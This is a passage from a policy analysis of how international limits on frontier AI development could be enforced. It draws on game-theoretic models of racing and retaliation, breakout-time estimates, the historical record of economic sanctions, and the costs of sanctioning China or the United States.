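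Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about cooperation. They consider the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained but would race if the other raced. In their model, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Retaliation against a state that is racing is credible because the other state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. They think fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to enforce restraint.

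With these payoffs, the penance phase fails because a punisher gets 2 by developing alone but would get 10 by forgiving. This matters a good deal if one government sees the payoffs differently, but hardly at all if both states have the same payoffs, because the offender would then also have had to give up 10 for 2 to breach.

### Breakout time and punishment time

A successful breach could end the repeated game if it gave the defector a decisive advantage, for example by letting it disable its rival's nuclear forces. A government that expected this would care little about what the others might do two years later.

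The punisher's threat has to work within the breakout time, which is how long the defector needs after the breach begins to reach the capability the limits were meant to prevent. In that time, the punisher must detect the breach, decide what to do, restart its own programme and make enough progress to deny the defector its advantage.

Gan estimates one version of this period, the time a follower six months behind would need to catch a leader that had stopped. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months, twice the original gap, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to copy as it catches up. This time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips to use.

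| Secret breach by | At the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower six months behind, with much less compute | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| A follower six months behind, with equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| An equal rival, if 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |

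If the weaker follower broke the limits on the first day of the pause and inspectors took ten months to find out, the leader could still restart in time. If the breach came a year into the pause, the same delay would make it too late for the leader to restart.

A credible threat to restart can deter a breach even if detection is uncertain. In Gan's baseline, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 by complying, 3.2 from a breach that succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches the breach in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. As the time available for detection shrinks, however, inspectors must work faster to maintain that chance, which raises the cost of monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These dates depend on invented payoffs, and an agreement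 that also limited the number of chips should last longer, because growth in compute shortens the time available.

Being overtaken may also matter less than these figures imply. Gan calculates that if the leader paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the start, the follower would pull ahead, but the leader would restart with far more chips and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Late retaliation could therefore work if reaching that milestone first is what matters, but it would fail if the follower could use a temporary lead to do lasting harm.

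All these estimates could be too long if AI systems can do AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times may then be very short even for a state with limited compute. Governments might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify.

The threat's credibility also depends on how quickly the punisher could resume development. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. A state that had dismantled its data centres to comply could need that long to begin retaliating, whereas a defector that had hidden its chips would not need to build anything. Keeping idle data centres in reserve would make the threat more credible, but it would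 also give every member the means to break the limits quickly.

Finke also estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If China broke the limits, the United States could resume development with a lead, but if the United States broke them, China would have to make up the seven months plus any ground it lost before detecting the breach. The threat to resume development therefore probably restrains a follower better than a leader.

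### A calculation in which the agreement holds

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when the prospect of a renewed race would be enough to keep two powers in an agreement. The guarantees would come from a tamper-resistant processor added to AI chips. It could prove to other states what computations a chip had run, or block forbidden ones.

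In their Appendix B, a power values the continuing agreement at 1 and winning a race at *W*. It values both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *r*, and the chance that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe, is *q*. Neither power gains by defecting if

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *r*, so the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 74%. A defector would need odds of about three to one in its favour, and they think that the chips could reveal a breach too quickly for that. (Their main text says that winning should be worth at least 1.5 times the status quo. This must be a slip, since the appendix assumes at most 1.5 and a higher value makes defection more tempting.)

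The same inequality gives quite different answers with other inputs:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that *W* would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources as much as those it already had. If *W* were 10, even a state with no head start, and so a 50% chance of winning, would defect unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 80%. They prefer a value of 1.5 because they expect states to care more about keeping what they have. They base their view of the risk on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they reason that an uncontrolled race would carry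 a higher risk.

They also state that no head start could make defection worthwhile once *r* exceeds 1/*W*. Their inequality actually gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third instead of two thirds when *W* is 1.5. The correction helps their case, because a smaller risk is then enough to deter defection.

The larger difficulty is that Aarne and Petrie's model assumes the other power always abandons the limits when it detects a breach. This is easy to justify if losing is as bad as a catastrophe, because a state that is going to lose anyway risks nothing by racing. Aarne and Petrie concede that real states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They note that this preference makes defection more tempting, but it also makes retaliation less attractive.

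Suppose that losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, and that the defector would win safely if nobody opposed it. With *W* at 1.5 and *q* at 74%, the punisher gets 0.5 by staying out and 0.76 × (1 − *r*) by racing, so it races only if *r* is below about 34%. Aarne and Petrie use 10%, which is well below that threshold, so the threat is still credible.

The threat of a permanent race holds up less well if the powers can renegotiate. In an even race each can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, compared with 1 under the agreement, so both would gain by calling the race off. Grim has the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie describe how the parties might recover from a violation that had not created too large an advantage, with the defector accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. That would be a sensible way to save an agreement, but a government that expected it would no longer fear a permanent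 race, and the calculation depends on that fear.

The speed of retaliation would depend on whether the chips only report what they run or block forbidden training. If they only report, either side can resume development as soon as it detects a breach. A defector that found a way around a block could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect reporting alone to be more stable, unless a breach could become decisive within hours, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

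### Would worried governments retaliate?

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, accepts in *The Closing Window* (2026) that leaders might shrink from enforcing an agreement with extreme measures such as military force, which would leave deterrence too weak. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

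This is plausible for sanctions or sabotage, where the punisher accepts a loss to reduce the danger. It seems backwards for in-kind retaliation, which increases the danger, so the less worried government's threat is more believable. In the illustrative example, a government that expects its own programme to add 8 points of risk would lose 80 by resuming development and gain at most 50. One that expects it to add 2 points would lose 20, and would retaliate against a defector that was still developing.

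Barnett's argument concerns leaders who take the risk seriously, but the defector is likely to be a state that does not. A government that thought its programme would add only half a point of risk would expect a loss of 5 and a gain of 10, so it would go ahead. If its rival thought retaliating would add 8 points of risk, the rival would hold back. By explaining publicly how dangerous AI is, the rival might even have helped the defector predict this.

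Barnett himself expects governments to disagree about how risky a given model is, and thinks the danger may be less apparent with systems that automate AI research than with more immediately capable ones. Finke points out that a state's assessment of AI may change faster than its views on other policies. Two governments that shared a fear when they signed might no longer share it after an election.

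The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) helps to show when disagreement matters. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner has raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would harm both states. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without this risk, so the pause resembles very careful development more than a ban.

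Their formulas are fairly reassuring about two equally capable states with the same fears. Suppose the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit of a safe win, each state would race if its rival raced, but neither would want to race if its rival had paused. Above 8.9, both states would fear losing control too much to retaliate against a breach, but the same fear would keep them from breaching in the first place.

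The reassurance no longer holds if the two states estimate the loss differently. If one estimates it at 1 and the other at 10, the first races and the second keeps pausing. Roussel and colleagues leave differences of belief to future work, but this result follows directly from their formulas, in which each state's choice depends only on its own estimate.

Unequal capability can produce the same result even when the states agree about the danger. Suppose that both put the loss at 2, and that the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both raced or both paused. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%, which makes the risk worthwhile for the follower. The leader does better to keep pausing, since it will probably win anyway and racing would only make its victory more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

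A worried government might still retaliate because of pressure at home. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and a rival state's public breach would give them a much better argument for being allowed to resume development. A defector could reasonably doubt that the government would manage to hold back its own industry for long while a competitor moved ahead. But the same companies would resist a return to the limits once the defector complied again. If the defector expected the race to continue anyway, it would have little reason to stop.

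## How often have threatened sanctions been imposed, and with what effect?

A government too afraid of advanced AI to resume developing it could still impose trade sanctions, which cost money but don't add to the danger. Since 1945, governments have threatened or imposed sanctions well over a thousand times. Scholars have counted how often the target gave in, but they have paid much less attention to how often governments carried out their threats.

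### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known estimate comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, in which Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 174 cases. They score each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. A case therefore counts if the target gave in partly and the sanctions helped substantially (3 × 3), but not if the target gave in completely for other reasons (4 × 2). An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound adds that satisfying angry voters at home does not count as success on this scale, although governments often impose sanctions for that purpose.

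By this measure, sanctions work about a third of the time. *Sanctions Effectiveness*, an online course text, gives a success rate of 36% for the book's 1985 edition and 34% for later ones. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) notes that in the 1990 edition the rate for sanctions imposed after 1973 was only 24%.

The true success rate may be far below a third. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 115 cases in the 1990 edition and accepted only 5 of the 40 claimed successes, or about 4% of all the cases. He concluded that 18 of the 40 disputes were settled by the direct or indirect use of force. In 8 others he found no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and 3 were too unclear to judge.

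Part of the gap arises because they asked different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, so he counts a case as a failure if sanctions weakened a government but an army removed it. He also excludes trade disputes and measures meant to weaken a rival's military rather than change its policies. His definition would cover an embargo meant to make a defector give up its model, but not a ban on chip sales meant only to slow its AI programme. His 4% figure is therefore little evidence of how well such a ban would work.

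Pape's explanation for the failures applies well to a major power. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, and a competent modern state can find substitutes for much of what it can no longer buy. Unpopular rulers can often shift the remaining hardship onto their opponents.

### How often do governments carry out their threats?

Both of these counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, also included threats. They searched news archives and found 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policies. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases (60%) and only threatened them in the other 567.

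The 60% figure is not the share of threats that governments carry out. Some of the 845 sanctions came without warning, which raises the figure, and many of the 567 threats ended because the target gave in and left nothing to carry out, which lowers it.

The published totals allow a rough correction. In 262 cases, the target gave in or reached a settlement before anyone imposed sanctions. If all of these are among the 567 threats that were not followed by sanctions, the other 305 threats produced neither a success nor sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases. If all 845 began with a threat, governments carried out about 73% of the threats that targets resisted. The true figure is lower if some sanctions came without a threat, but some of the 305 threats have unknown outcomes, and any that quietly succeeded would raise it.

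Many of these threats were also fairly weak. A threat counted if an official or a single legislator named the offending behaviour and said that sanctions were possible. If nobody mentioned the threat again for a year, Morgan and colleagues treated the case as over. A written treaty obligation might well be more effective than a legislator's remark.

How often the target gave way depends heavily on the definition of success:

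| What counts as success | Cases | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides settle | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sanctioning side gets more of what it wanted than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The higher figures are less encouraging for AI limits than they look, because 48% of the cases are purely trade disputes. The middle row also counts settlements in which the sanctioning side made concessions of its own. The deal the major power offered in the made-up case would therefore count as a success, although it would weaken deterrence.

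Sanctions by coalitions succeeded 51% of the time and sanctions by a single state 31%, using the strictest definition of success and leaving out unknown outcomes. Coalitions may have done better partly because governments find it easier to form one when they already expect to win.

More recent data show much the same results. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (2025) extends another large collection to 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. In the lecture slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) describes the record across five such collections, including this one and that of Morgan and colleagues, as "statistical mediocrity".

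### Successful threats are hard to count

A low success rate for imposed sanctions is also what we would expect if credible threats worked well. Suppose a hundred governments consider a breach, knowing that sanctions would follow. Eighty hold back because they trade heavily with the sanctioning states. The other twenty have little to lose and go ahead, and two of them later give in to the sanctions. The success rate of the imposed sanctions is 10%, yet the threat prevented eighty breaches. If a more frightening threat deterred ninety governments and none of the other ten gave in, the measured success rate would fall to zero.

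This is selection bias, which game theorists predicted before anyone had much data. In the models Drezner reviews, a government threatens sanctions, and the target either complies or stands firm. If it stands firm, the government either backs down or imposes them. Sanctions hurt both sides, so if each knew what the other would do, nobody would impose them. The target would give in to a threat it knew was real, and a government that would not carry out its threat would have no reason to make it. Sanctions happen in these models because the two sides misjudge each other, can't trust each other to keep a bargain, or are fighting over something they can't divide.

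To test the prediction, Drezner needed threats that never led to sanctions, which governments tend to keep secret in security disputes. The 1990 data of Hufbauer and colleagues include only five such threats, four of them coded as complete successes. Drezner therefore used 195 disputes in which the United States had threatened other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules, because American law makes those threats official and public. A dispute counted as a success only if the target changed its behaviour in practice, so passing new laws without enforcing them was not enough.

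The first two percentage columns in this table are Drezner's. The last is calculated from his case counts and shows how often sanctions followed when a threat had not already produced a significant concession.

| Dispute | Number | Success with a threat alone | Success after sanctions | Resisted threats carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% | 39% |
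| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% | 93% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% | 57% |

Threats alone worked better than sanctions in all three kinds of dispute, as the models predict, although for trade barriers the difference falls just short of statistical significance by the usual tests. As the last column shows, the United States carried out nearly all of its environmental threats when the target resisted, and those were the threats that worked best. It dropped two thirds of its trade threats when the target resisted, and trade threats worked much less well. Three categories are far too few to establish that carrying out threats made them more effective, and the environmental concessions may have been easier to make. But many of the environmental targets that suffered sanctions changed course within days, apparently because they had thought the United States was bluffing.

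Pape would object that we can learn little from trade disputes about more ambitious political demands. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower the success rates of both threats and sanctions, without changing which succeeds more often. His reply is reasonable, and threats also succeeded more often in the data of Morgan and colleagues, which include security disputes. When settlements are counted as successes, 46% of their threat-only cases succeeded, compared with 37% of those with sanctions, a much smaller gap than Drezner's.

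Selection bias can also make threats look more effective than they are. Drezner notes that governments may consider sanctions but say nothing because they expect them to fail. If diplomats mostly threaten countries that are likely to give in, recorded threats will have a higher success rate than threats under a treaty would, because a treaty would commit its members to threaten every state, including the strongest.

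His own earlier model gives a further reason for doubt. In it, governments impose sanctions and win no concessions when the demand is all or nothing and both sides expect more disputes, because conceding now would weaken a side in the next one. The United States and China certainly expect future conflict. A demand over AI is partly divisible, since a defector could surrender some of its chips or accept more inspectors, but deleting a model is essentially all or nothing.

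### Did sanctions deter nuclear weapons programmes?

Most of the threats in these studies were meant to reverse what governments were already doing. Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave out most threats meant to deter. They point out that the United States has, in a sense, a standing threat of sanctions against every state that might explode a nuclear device, and that counting each state that never does so as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work. An AI treaty would also be a standing threat to every member, and the governments it deterred would not appear in their data.

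The nearest equivalent is the American effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that sanctions since the late 1970s did not stop weapons programmes that were already under way, but that the threat of sanctions deterred other countries from starting one if they depended on the United States for trade or security. The study draws on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new collection of US sanctions cases, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes.

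Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In the 1970s the US Congress began to pass laws that required penalties for nuclear violations, which made it harder for a president to decide case by case that an offender was too useful to punish. A government considering a bomb could then take the threat of sanctions seriously. According to Miller, only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons after that, and these were the governments least likely to yield when sanctions were imposed.

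Reviewers of Miller's work for the international security forum ISSF think he gives too little weight to the Soviet Union's role and to the controls that nuclear suppliers adopted from the mid-1970s. A country that can't buy a reprocessing plant may abandon its programme whether or not it fears sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan also relied on the United States for protection against a much larger enemy, as well as for trade. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the deterrence came from economic penalties.

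Still, this is the best evidence that sanctions can prevent the kind of act AI limits would forbid. It covers a dangerous technology with military value, and the deterred governments gave up something they seem to have wanted.

Even in the nuclear field, though, governments do not punish all violators alike. Kaplow (2015) argues that before deciding whether to punish a violator, states look at which other treaties in the field it has joined as a sign of its intentions. The three cases below show other reasons for leniency.

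### India and Pakistan, 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. The United States had threatened sanctions for such tests in a law that left President Bill Clinton almost no choice about imposing them. He had to end most aid and arms sales, withdraw government credit, oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, and stop American banks from lending to either government. He did so within days of each country's first test.

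Congress began to undo the sanctions almost at once. Pakistan was an important customer for wheat from the north-western United States, and its purchases depended on credit guarantees that the law now forbade. On 9 July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm exports, and Clinton signed the exemption five days later, less than seven weeks after Pakistan's last test. In October Congress let him waive many of the other penalties for a year. He did so within weeks, partly because Pakistan was close to defaulting on its foreign debt and needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund. A later law made the waiver power permanent. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining penalties for the tests on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

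Pakistan bore most of the cost because it relied on foreign lending far more than India did. Private trade with both countries largely continued. American farmers would have borne a visible share of the cost, but the exemption came in time for the next big wheat sale. Canada and Japan also imposed penalties, while France and Russia declined to.

Neither India nor Pakistan gave up its weapons. Both soon declared a halt to testing and have kept to it, but the sanctions were probably not the reason, since each had already shown that its bombs worked. In 2008, ten years after India's tests, the United States and the other main nuclear suppliers opened civil nuclear trade to India, even though it had kept its weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

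In this case the president kept the commitment to automatic sanctions at the moment of crisis, when many people would predict that punishers would break it. The legislature that had made the law changed it once a domestic industry faced a loss. The punishers therefore softened the sanctions without having to negotiate a pardon with the offenders. This kind of softening may be harder for a treaty to prevent than an open bargain, because each exemption looks small and has a respectable reason.

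### North Korea

North Korea has faced much heavier sanctions for much longer, and has kept its weapons. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium production in return for energy supplies and better relations, including an easing of sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years, but the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea then began to enrich uranium in secret, and the United States abandoned the deal. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller's commentary for the think tank CNAS, summarizes this history.

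The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within five days of its first nuclear test, in October 2006. The sanctions at first mainly covered weapons and luxury goods and left most ordinary trade alone. The Council tightened them as North Korea carried out five more tests up to 2017, but some of the measures still had large gaps. A ban on North Korean coal in March 2016 exempted sales for "livelihood purposes", which let much of the trade continue. The Council capped coal exports later that year and banned them outright only in August 2017.

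The gaps in the sanctions largely reflected which countries stood to lose from them. The United States traded almost nothing with North Korea, so it could support almost any embargo at little cost. China accounted for around nine tenths of North Korea's trade and had the most to lose if its neighbour collapsed. It voted for the sanctions but insisted on weaker terms and enforced them unevenly. Within North Korea, the rulers kept the weapons programme going while workers in export industries lost their livelihoods. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones.

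North Korea fits Miller's theory because its government was isolated and had little trade with the United States to lose. Its resistance is little evidence of whether sanctions would deter a country that depends on world markets. The Agreed Framework suggests a different weakness, the difficulty of convincing a government that compliance will bring relief. Miller argues that the United States has made this harder by repeatedly penalising countries that had limited their nuclear programmes. His other examples include Iraq, Libya and the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal.

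### Russia, 2022

Most past targets were small or isolated, but Russia was one of the world's largest energy exporters. From late 2021, the United States and its allies warned that they would impose severe sanctions if Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway on 24 February 2022.

The allies then quickly imposed much of what they had threatened. They froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks out of the international payments system, and restricted technology exports. But the European Union had been getting around 40% of its imported gas from Russia, and the early measures largely protected that trade. The US Treasury licensed payments for energy, and some of the banks that handled those payments kept their access to the payments system. The European ban on seaborne crude oil took effect only in December, more than nine months after the invasion,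 and exempted pipeline oil. The allies also capped the price of Russian oil, aiming to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market.

Higher oil and gas prices gave Russia a record trade surplus in 2022, and its economy shrank by only a percent or two that year. European households and manufacturers paid much higher energy bills, partly because Russia cut off most of its gas to Europe, even though the sanctioning states had tried to keep gas out of the dispute.

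*The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* estimates the effect of sanctions on Russia's trade by comparing actual trade with the trade expected from the size of each economy and other factors. Trade between Russia and the sanctioning countries fell by a statistically significant but relatively small amount on average, and the effect varied widely, even within the European Union. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* also finds that trade costs fell between Russia and each of India, China and Turkey. These savings may have offset the sanctions, or even left Russia better off.

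Drezner's slides list the sanctions on Russia among the high-profile failures. That is fair if the aim was to prevent or reverse the invasion, but the sanctions were also meant to make the war harder to fight. The record on follow-through is more mixed. Governments imposed sanctions on a nuclear-armed power at real cost to themselves, which Russia may not have expected, but they postponed the sanctions that would have hurt both sides most.

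### Which lessons apply to AI limits?

The nuclear evidence applies best to small and medium-sized states. If the United States and China both supported AI limits, a country that relied on either of them for trade or protection would be in a similar position to the countries that Miller thinks sanctions deterred. Laws passed in advance that required penalties would make the threat more believable. The Indian and Pakistani case suggests that these laws should also deal with exporters who would want an exemption within weeks of the sanctions being imposed, perhaps by compensating them.

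Much less of this evidence applies to the United States and China. Morgan and colleagues count 103 sanctions cases against the United States, more than against any other country, and China was the target in about 3% of all their cases. They don't report how many of these were ordinary trade disputes, but the most frequent targets were the United States, Japan and South Korea, which suggests that many were. In more political disputes, governments have tended to treat the strongest states gently. Cato Unbound cites the symbolic measures that the United States took against the Soviet Union after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and the mild ones that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

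Miller's result also depends on a punisher that other countries could not easily replace. It therefore offers no guidance if the United States is the defector, and little if China is, because most of the states asked to punish China would be its trading partners. Russia partly replaced its old customers with new ones, and a larger defector would presumably have more to offer them.

Sanctions are also slow compared with AI development. Pape recounts that in December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, but that history suggested this would take one or two years. Gan's estimates of breakout time range from just over one month to 12 months. Sanctions that took two years to work would come too late to stop a breach, so almost all their value would have to come from deterrence.

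Nuclear tests shake the ground, so nobody doubted that India and Pakistan had tested weapons. A forbidden training run would be easier to dispute, and a government reluctant to impose sanctions could use the doubt as a reason to wait.

The incentive to forgive an AI defector may also be stronger. India's bombs were of no use to the countries that had punished it, and they eventually relented because they wanted India as a partner for other reasons. A defector with a powerful AI model would have something the punishing countries might want, and it could offer them access in exchange for lifting the sanctions.

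## What would it cost to sanction China or the United States?

A government deciding whether to impose an embargo on a major power can compare what the embargo would cost with what it might achieve. In the simplest version of this test, the embargo is worth imposing only if

chance of restoring compliance × value of compliance > cost to the punisher.

Suppose an embargo would cost the punisher 0.5% of its GDP a year for two years, or 1% of a year's GDP in total. If it has a one-in-three chance of success, about the rate that Hufbauer and colleagues found for past sanctions, compliance must be worth at least 3% of a year's GDP to the punisher to justify the embargo. These numbers are only illustrative, and this threshold depends heavily on the chance of success.

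| Chance that sanctions restore compliance | Value needed if they cost 1% of GDP | Value needed if they cost 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (coalitions, in the data of Morgan and colleagues) | 2% of GDP | 10% of GDP |
| 33% (roughly the rate of Hufbauer and colleagues) | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 4% (Pape) | 25% | 125% |

Three per cent of GDP is not much to a government that takes the danger of AI seriously. If a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of ten years' GDP, compliance that lowered its probability by 0.3 percentage points would be worth 3% of a year's GDP. But locking away the model in the hypothetical case would hardly reduce the risk, since people already use larger ones, so the reason to punish such a breach is mostly to prevent later breaches.

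That adds a second benefit to the test. Suppose the embargo would lower the chance of another breach from 50% to 30%, and that another breach would cost the punisher 4% of GDP. Deterrence is then worth 0.8% of GDP, which covers most of the embargo's 1% cost. Restoring compliance now has to be worth only 0.6% of GDP.

Each of the eleven punishers would still get this benefit if it stayed out of the embargo and the other ten went ahead. If one country's absence would weaken the deterrent by only a tenth, that country would save 1% of GDP by staying out and lose 0.08% through weaker deterrence. It might still join to keep the others from leaving, but the total benefit to the group would not be enough to persuade it.

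The embargo must also be worth more to a punisher than the deal on offer. If full compliance is worth 3% of the punisher's GDP, an embargo with a one-in-three chance of success has an expected benefit of 1%, which only covers its cost. If the major power's offer to lock the model away and admit inspectors is worth 2%, the punisher would have to value deterrence at more than 2% of GDP to refuse it.

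### What each side could withhold

Sanctions by a single country, even the largest, mostly divert China's trade to other markets. China appears more exposed than the United States to a loss of trade between them. In 2024, the United States bought about $439 billion of goods from China, equal to 1.5% of American GDP, and sold China about $144 billion, or 0.5%. China's exports to the United States were nearly 3% of Chinese GDP and around 15% of all its exports. The American share of China's exports fell to about 11% in 2025 as tariffs rose, but China's total exports still grew by more than 5% because its companies sold more to Southeast Asia, Africa and Europe.

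Stopping the diversion would take many more countries, and they would have more to lose. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that about 70% of economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023.

The value of trade is also a poor guide to how much damage a sudden stop would do. The lack of a magnet worth a few dollars can delay production of a car if no other supplier makes it. Many such magnets contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals also used in wind turbines and missile guidance. China has an unusually strong position in these and other minerals, according to figures from the International Energy Agency in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) and from the US Geological Survey in The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

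| Material | China's share of world production |
|---|---|
| Rare earths for magnets, mined (2024) | 60% |
| Rare earths for magnets, refined (2024) | 91% |
| Primary low-purity gallium (2025) | 99% |
| Natural graphite (2025) | About 80% |
| Antimony, mined (2025) | 36% |

China's share of finished permanent magnets is even higher than its share of refining. Other countries have the ores and could build refineries, but that would take years, so a coalition that wanted to threaten China credibly would have to start building long before any breach.

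In advanced chips, the United States and its partners have the advantage. Taiwan makes around nine tenths of the most advanced ones, and China still needs foreign machines to make its own. But companies that make these machines would lose revenue if they stopped selling to China. ASML and its American counterpart, Applied Materials, each earned more than a third of their revenue there in 2024. For older chips, the United States and its partners depend on China. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) lists older chips and the active ingredients of medicines among the products for which Europe may rely too much on one country.

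Financial sanctions are probably the most powerful American weapon. The dollar is on one side of almost nine in ten currency trades, so a bank that loses access to it can do little international business. The allies used these sanctions against Russia in 2022, but the four largest banks in the world are Chinese, and cutting them off would interrupt payments for imports that most countries need. China holds over $3 trillion in foreign reserves, about ten times the Russian reserves that the allies froze. It owns around $700 billion of US government debt and could raise American borrowing costs by selling it quickly, though this would drive down the price of its own holdings.

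Cloud computing gives the United States much more power over Europe than over China. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, whereas Chinese companies mostly use Alibaba, Huawei and other domestic providers.

American companies now rely on Chinese AI models, many of which anyone can download. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal services firm Harvey among their users. He also cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap alternatives, so the share across all businesses may be lower. A ban on Chinese models would still raise costs for many American firms, and the government would have to justify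 the ban to them.

### Estimates of a complete break

In 2023, Aiyar and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that world output would fall by 0.2% to 7% if trade between rival blocs largely stopped. The loss would be at the low end if barriers were modest and companies adapted easily, and at the high end if barriers were severe and companies struggled to adapt. If the blocs also stopped sharing technology, some countries could lose 8 to 12% of their output.

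In a model by Góes and Bekkers, published through the World Trade Organization in 2022, the worst-hit regions lose as much as 12% of their welfare when world trade splits into a US bloc and a Chinese bloc. The poorest regions lose the most because trade lets them learn from foreign technology. Many of the states that would suffer most from a long embargo therefore have no frontier AI industry and might see the dispute as somebody else's.

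The cost also depends on how quickly trade ends. Economists writing for Germany's Kiel Institute estimated in 2023 that an abrupt end to trade with China would shrink the German economy by around 5% at first and by about 1.5% after companies had adjusted. If the loss were 5% in the first year of an embargo and 1.5% in the second, the total would be 6.5% of a year's GDP. With a one-in-three chance of success, Germany would need to value China's compliance at almost 20% of a year's GDP to justify the embargo, unless deterrence made up the difference.

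These models describe a lasting division of the world economy, which is more drastic than most sanctions. A ban on some machines or a 20% tariff would cost far less. The models also generally leave out panic in financial markets and government aid to the industries that sanctions hurt. They are most useful for ruling out the idea that a complete embargo on China would cost a coalition only a fraction of a percent of GDP.

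### Tariffs as high as an embargo

In April 2025, the United States and China came close to an embargo that neither intended. On 2 April, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, and China retaliated. Within ten days, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and banned exports of items with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations.

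The United States exempted smartphones and computers from its new tariffs almost at once. The highest rates lasted about a month. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30% and China cut its to 10%. Treasury Secretary Bessent compared the earlier rates to an embargo and said that neither side wanted one.

This is discouraging for anyone counting on a two-year embargo. But the aims of the tariffs were never clear, so it is hard to tell what China could have done to end them sooner. The United States was also imposing tariffs on the allies it would have needed in a coalition. A government responding to a dangerous breach could expect more help abroad and more patience at home, although higher prices would be just as unpopular.

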